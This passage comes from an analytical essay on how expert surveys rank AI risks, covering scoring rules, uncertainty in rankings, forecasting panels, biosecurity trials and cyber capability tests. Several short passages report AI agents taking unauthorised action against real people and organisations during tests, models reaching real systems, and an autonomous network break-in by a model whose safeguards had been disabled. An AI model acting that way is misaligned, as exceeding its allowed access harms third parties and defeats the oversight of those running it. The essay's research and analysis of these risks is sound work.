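| Autonomous systems | **4** | 4 | 12 |
| Cyber misuse | 3 | 7 | **17** |
| CBRN | 0 | **10** | 10 |
| Disinformation | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Job losses | 0 | 3 | 6 |

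Each of the three main risks comes top under a different scoring rule. Everyone put CBRN in their top three, but nobody ranked it first. Autonomous systems received the most first places, even though six people left them out.

The best rule depends on the purpose. Counting first places suits an organisation that can work on only one problem, while the top-three share is better for finding risks that few people would ignore. The points system uses more of the information but assumes that the gap between first and second place equals the gap between second and third. If surveyors publish how many first, second and third places each risk received, readers can apply whichever rule they prefer.

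The Delphi team could report only the top-three share, because it asked experts to pick up to three risks without ordering them. The team avoided a full ranking of all 24 risks because that would have taken a lot of effort and given unreliable results near the bottom. Pilot participants also found ranking beyond the top few artificial. These are good reasons not to ask for a full ranking, but ordering three choices would have been much easier.

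### The same average with different agreement

Data centre security and the methodology of AI evaluations both averaged 4.14 for importance in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, but the published variances show that raters agreed much more about evaluation methodology. All 14 people who rated it gave it a 3, 4 or 5. Of the seven who rated data centre security, either two disagreed that it was important or one strongly disagreed, and most of the others gave it a 5.

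A funder should treat these results differently. The dissenters on data centre security may have known of a serious obstacle or misunderstood the question. Asking them why they disagreed would probably be more useful than refining the average.

A narrow confidence interval doesn't mean that experts agree. The average for dangerous capabilities is 21.5%, with an interval of about 5 points either side, which implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 27 points. Since nobody could answer below zero, many experts must have answered well below the average and some far above it. Surveying more people would narrow the interval even if they disagreed just as much.

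People can also agree on the order of risks while disagreeing about the size of each one, as the four experts did when they all put A above B. To measure agreement on rank, a surveyor should report the share of respondents who put one risk above the other. If half choose each order, the two risks may have equal averages because respondents are split, not because everyone considers the risks equally serious.

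### What the intervals assume

These calculations treat respondents as a random sample from a larger group, but the Delphi panel was not chosen at random. Its confidence intervals show how much the averages might change if the team drew another panel from a hypothetical pool of similar people. They don't show how far that pool differs from AI experts in general.

Greenland and colleagues describe confidence intervals as "a best-case measure" of uncertainty because they rely on ideal assumptions. If chance could explain a lead even under those assumptions, readers shouldn't generalise from it. Even when the lead is large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, the surveyor still has to consider whether the respondents represent the group being studied.

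More of the 213 Delphi respondents chose weapons than dangerous capabilities, and sampling error doesn't change that count. But it matters for headlines about what "experts" think, which usually refer to a much larger group. Even the same 213 people might answer differently a week later.

### Publishing a range of ranks

*Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) explains how to calculate a range of plausible ranks for each option in a poll where each person chooses one. The method compares every pair of options using only the people who chose one of the two. If the options were really tied, each of those people would be equally likely to have chosen either, so the analyst can calculate how often chance would produce a lead as large as the observed one.

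An option's best plausible rank is one more than the number of options clearly ahead of it. Its worst is the total number of options minus the number clearly behind it. If two of 24 risks were clearly ahead of cyber misuse and 15 clearly behind, it could plausibly rank anywhere from third to ninth.

Tests have to be stricter when there are many comparisons. A list of 24 risks contains 276 pairs, and if all the risks were tied, tests with a 5% error rate would flag about 14 pairs as different. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Even for only the ten pairs among the Delphi study's top five risks, the threshold would fall from 0.05 to 0.005. The difference between dangerous capabilities and false information has a P value of about 0.01, so it would no longer be statistically significant.

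Another way to estimate the uncertainty in a ranking is to resample the answers repeatedly and record how often each option takes each place. Bazylik and colleagues show that this gives misleadingly narrow ranges of ranks when options are nearly tied, as the leading AI risks often are.

The ranges of ranks for a subgroup can be precise. Among 234 Australian voters in Greater Melbourne, the Greens' range contained only fourth place. In the seven least populous territories, which had between 2 and 26 respondents each, the ranges were too wide to be informative. Only 25 people answered the chemical and biological weapons section of the national security survey, so the ranges in a detailed ranking from that group would probably be too wide as well.

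Top-three questions need a method that accounts for people who choose both options, such as the variance formula above. *csranks* (2024) describes free software that calculates ranges from estimates and their uncertainty, for one option, all of them or the top few. Surveyors could publish these ranges beside the number of raters and the full spread of answers. MIT's *Delphi findings* already lets readers switch its severity chart from an average to the full distribution.

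In the Delphi top-three question, 57 of 213 people chose weapons and cyberattacks, which put it in first place. Allowing for noise, its rank could be anywhere from first to fifth or lower, unless an unusually large number of people chose both it and the risks ranked just below it. Publishing how many people chose each pair of risks would show whether they did.

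## Can the rankings be checked against forecasts, tests and incidents?

Even if a perfectly representative survey ranked one risk clearly first, it would show only what experts believe. Checking whether they are right requires comparing their answers with events, which provide much more evidence about cyber misuse than about autonomous systems or CBRN threats. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Forecasters can use those totals as a base rate, a record of how often or how badly something has happened before, and can score this year's forecast when the next total comes out.

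Mass-casualty CBRN attacks are rare, and nobody has yet seen people lose control of AI on a large scale. A record with few or no such events doesn't narrow down their odds much. If a human-caused epidemic had a 0.3% chance of happening each year, the chance of fifty years without one would be 86%. At 1.5% a year, it would still be 47%. Fifty years without an epidemic would therefore barely help to distinguish a low estimate from one five times higher. When an expert ranks cyber misuse against CBRN threats, others can check the cyber judgment but mostly not the CBRN one.

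The FBI's total is only a rough guide to cyber misuse because it includes fraud, which often involves tricking a person rather than attacking a computer, and crimes committed without AI.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict important events, launched a panel of 339 experts in November 2025 and surveys them roughly every month. The experts come from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked this panel, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) about major AI risks.

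One question was whether AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. When forecasters explained how such an event might happen, they most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

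This puts cyberattacks ahead of CBRN, which presumably falls under deliberate weaponisation, but the 50-death threshold favours frequent dangers over rare, enormous ones. The infrastructure errors don't fit the three-way ranking, because they can happen without an attacker or a system that escapes its operators' control.

The panel also estimated the chance of a much larger AI-related catastrophe that would kill over a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

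| Experts' median estimate of an AI-related catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The expected speed of AI progress therefore matters a great deal, multiplying the risk by five over the longer periods and by more than twelve up to 2030. Experts who disagree only about whether progress will be slow or rapid could give very different figures.

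Compared with these forecasts, the national security practitioners seem less alarmed than their 33% for loss of control might suggest. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 40% of them saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people by 2050. The median estimate was therefore below 5%, for an event about one-eightieth the size of the one the forecasting panel considered.

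The panel's answers also bear on Vasco Grilo's complaint that the Delphi study measured only risks from AI, not total risk. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, the share attributed to AI was about 30%. These percentages can't settle Grilo's complaint, because forecasters disagreed about what to attribute to AI. Some thought AI was becoming so entangled with everything else that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe that didn't involve it, while others considered the non-AI dangers substantial.

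### Why the Delphi figures are so much higher

Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments gave much lower estimates than their own panel, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but those estimates were for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, while the panel's were for one that kills one million.

| Estimate | What counts | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel, dangerous capabilities only | A million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm, by 2030 | 21.5% |
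| Forecasting panel's experts, all AI | 50 deaths or $100 billion, by 2031 | About 15% |
| Forecasting panel's experts, all AI | More than 10% of humanity, by 2030 | 0.08% to 1% |
| Earlier tournaments | 800 million deaths, by 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |

The 15% is a rough calculation. Experts gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if one happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031.

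The Delphi figure (21.5%) and the highest tournament figure (0.35%) could both be right if one in 61 Delphi-style catastrophes killed 800 million people. For the lowest tournament figure (0.01%), the share would have to be one in 2,150. The forecasting panel's experts estimated the risk of both smaller and larger events, and their answers imply that between one in 15 and one in 190 of the smaller events would reach the larger size. Different thresholds could therefore explain the gap between the Delphi figure and the highest tournament figure, but probably not the gap between the Delphi figure and the lowest.

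Thresholds also don't explain why the Delphi figure is higher than the 15% in the second row. The 15% estimate covers every kind of AI risk and needs only 50 deaths, so it should be the larger one. The Delphi panellists may have been counting political harm or losses accumulated over several years, neither of which would qualify as a single event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, or they may have been more worried. The published averages don't distinguish between these explanations.

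Saeri and colleagues describe their panel's judgments as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", or a factor of ten. This is some reassurance about the general level of the estimates, but it can't validate the ranking, because the highest estimate is less than five times the lowest. The panel put the chance of each of the 24 risks causing a catastrophe at between about 5% and 21.5%.

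The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced a rough ranking from 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both groups considered biological risk less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. But forecasters could have counted a virus designed with AI under either AI or biology, so the ranking doesn't show that they considered loss of control more dangerous than AI-assisted bioterrorism. The organisers also put the question on engineered diseases in a separate survey, without the usual rounds of debate, for fear of spreading dangerous ideas.

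### How accurate are the experts?

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 short-term questions from that tournament were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. But both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters were further off, as the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains. Language models scored much higher than both groups had predicted on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

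This is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk from 2022, since people who expect weaker AI will probably expect it to do less damage. It doesn't prove them wrong, because someone can foresee rapid progress and still think a catastrophe unlikely. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the near future, and nobody has a comparable record of predicting disasters that may happen once or never.

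Waiting to see what happens won't help much either. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 21.5% chance by 2030 and another gives it 0.35%. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, the first person had given that outcome a 78.5% chance and the second 99.65%, a ratio of 1.27 to 1 in the second person's favour. An observer who began by trusting both equally should then give the second person only a 56% chance of being right.

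### The epidemic study

The best chance to compare experts' judgments with measurements is in biology. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports estimates by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters of the risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in laboratory experiments.

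Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The specialists had misjudged the timing of a development in their own field that they thought would multiply the risk by five.

The experts also estimated how much safeguards would help. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

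AI has now met the condition attached to the 1.5% annual risk estimate, but a later panel still gave a lower figure. Some months after the o3 result, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents' median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. They were different people from the earlier panel, and their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the figure slightly. Perhaps forecasters find a test result more alarming when it is hypothetical than after it has happened and no epidemic has followed.

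Both estimates also cover accidents. Parry and colleagues count a laboratory leak as a "human-caused" outbreak, so even a perfect estimate would not measure CBRN misuse alone.

### When a prediction met a laboratory

The same panel predicted the results of an unusually direct test of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. A random half could use only the internet. The rest could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The figures below show the share of each group that completed all three core tasks, and what the forecasters had expected.

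| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, even though they were the most familiar with the work, perhaps because people who have done something for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. But only 17 virologists took part, and the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Parry and colleagues found the same order in more than three-quarters of their resampled data, which is only suggestive evidence.

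The trial was also small, with percentages that fit five successes among 76 people without AI and four among 77 with it. With those counts, AI could still have raised the success rate by about six percentage points, but an increase of 15 points, the gap between the median forecasts, looks very unlikely. The models it tested are now well over a year old.

In the two biology studies, experts expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a test, but to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. A survey respondent who corrects for only one of these opposite errors could make their ranking of CBRN threats much less accurate.

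Accuracy on the trial had little connection with views about epidemics. The 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. This difference is much smaller than the disagreement within the panel, where the middle half of estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Surveying only the best short-term forecasters would therefore still produce a wide range of answers about rare disasters.

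### What a capability test adds

The rankings can also be checked against tests of what AI can do, such as tests of hacking. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, broke into it without human help in all 12 of its runs. As recently as April 2026, the institute had announced the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

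Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the institute spent five months building the test network, Zero Energy. The model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected the network to hold out much longer, so people who build these tests can also underestimate AI progress.

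This is strong evidence against anyone who ranks cyber misuse low because they think AI isn't good enough at hacking. It says less about how much damage to expect, which depends on three things:

expected damage = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The test is evidence only about the second, and only for one network. Twelve successes in twelve runs would be consistent with a true success rate on that network as low as about 78%. The institute had disabled the model's safeguards, so the result doesn't apply to the version the public uses. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might notice the intruder within those 15 hours, or it might have much weaker defences than Zero Energy.

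In biology, the number of attempts is the hardest part to estimate, because so few people have tried to cause an epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates it from historical cases, expert judgment and comparisons with similar events. Its model assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds an expected 12,000 deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the rise in probability gives an average toll of about 1.4 million per epidemic. The conclusion depends heavily on this toll, which tests of AI models cannot measure.

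The AI Security Institute's recent biological work also concerns single links in this chain. In October 2026, it reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data of openly available protein models worked, but that someone who trained a model further might undo the effect. A policymaker can use this finding to judge the safeguard, but it doesn't show how many people would try to get round it or what they would do afterwards.

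The British government announced an earlier report on the institute's tests in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, and said there that the findings were neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk.

### From capability to attacks

For cyber misuse, there is now some evidence of what happens once the capability exists. In September 2026, software companies were issuing security patches at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). At the start of November, British officials were still waiting for one (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

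The rise had therefore begun while experts were still saying they couldn't see it. Someone who ranked cyber misuse lower in October because the predicted attacks hadn't come would have been too hasty. For CBRN and loss of control, a rise could take even longer to notice because nobody publishes regular counts of attempts.

The attacks were also less unusual than the Zero Energy result might suggest. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as finding that none of the weaknesses were "new or novel". Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap AI models to find old weaknesses faster, and basic security would have stopped nearly all of the attacks.

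This fits what the cyber specialists in the national security survey expected a few months earlier. Many more of them gave a critical rating to AI that finds and exploits software flaws than to entirely new attack techniques. This is one of the few rankings in these surveys that events have begun to test, and so far they support it. But it compares one kind of cyberattack with another, so it can't show whether cyber misuse should rank above CBRN threats.

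### A survey that closed too early

The national security survey closed on 15 July 2026, just before a series of AI security incidents became public in July and August. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, mostly using basic methods. The AI Security Institute found that agents in one of its own tests had taken unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations, but DataCentreNews UK reported that the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

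Tkeshelashvili, the survey's lead author, said she was "sure they would have influenced the results", and offered the findings as a baseline. She is probably right, but which answers would have changed is hard to predict. If a model got into someone else's server during a test, one respondent might worry more about hacking and another about losing control of AI. A third who already expected such incidents would have no reason to change their answers.

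The incidents are also less direct evidence for the survey's 33% for loss of control than they seem. The Institute for Security and Technology says that question is about AI that operates beyond human control "with no way to regain it", so an incident that ends when somebody stops the test would not count. Such an incident could still change a respondent's estimate, but nobody knows what share of small escapes would turn into large ones.

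AI changes fast enough that a survey can miss important events within days of closing. The forecasting panel finished its questions on 10 June 2026, including one on when a major government would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days later, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't meet the question's definition because the models were already public, but the forecasters would surely have wanted to take it into account.

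### Asking the same people again

To measure how much an event changes a ranking, surveyors need to question the same people again. If they recruit a new group, the ranking could change because opinions have changed or only because different people answered.

Returning to the same people also makes small changes easier to detect. If each survey has n respondents and individual answers have a variance of σ², the variance of the change in the average is:

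two separate groups: 2σ² ÷ n

the same people twice: 2σ²(1 − r) ÷ n

The correlation between people's first and second answers is r. If r is 0.8, re-surveying the 111 national security practitioners would measure a change as precisely as two separate surveys of 555 people each.

Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters how the laboratory trial had turned out and surveyed them again. Of the original 77, 65 responded. Their median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. Surveying the same people twice also showed that 26 had lowered their estimates, 30 had left them unchanged and nine had raised them. Two separate samples could not have shown these individual changes.

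Even this doesn't isolate the effect of the trial. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, three months of other news had passed, and the 12 people who dropped out might have reacted differently. A stronger design would give a random half of the respondents a summary of the new evidence before they answer and give it to the other half afterwards. It is too late to do this for the summer's incidents, since most national security practitioners will have read about them, but surveyors could have the design ready for the next laboratory trial or test result.

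A standing panel can make such comparisons routinely if it repeats its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has mostly changed subjects, covering robotics, economic effects, security and AI research, with the benefits of AI to follow. If it asked the same people the question about the causes of a major AI disaster every six months, it could show whether cyberattacks rise or fall on the list as they become more common.
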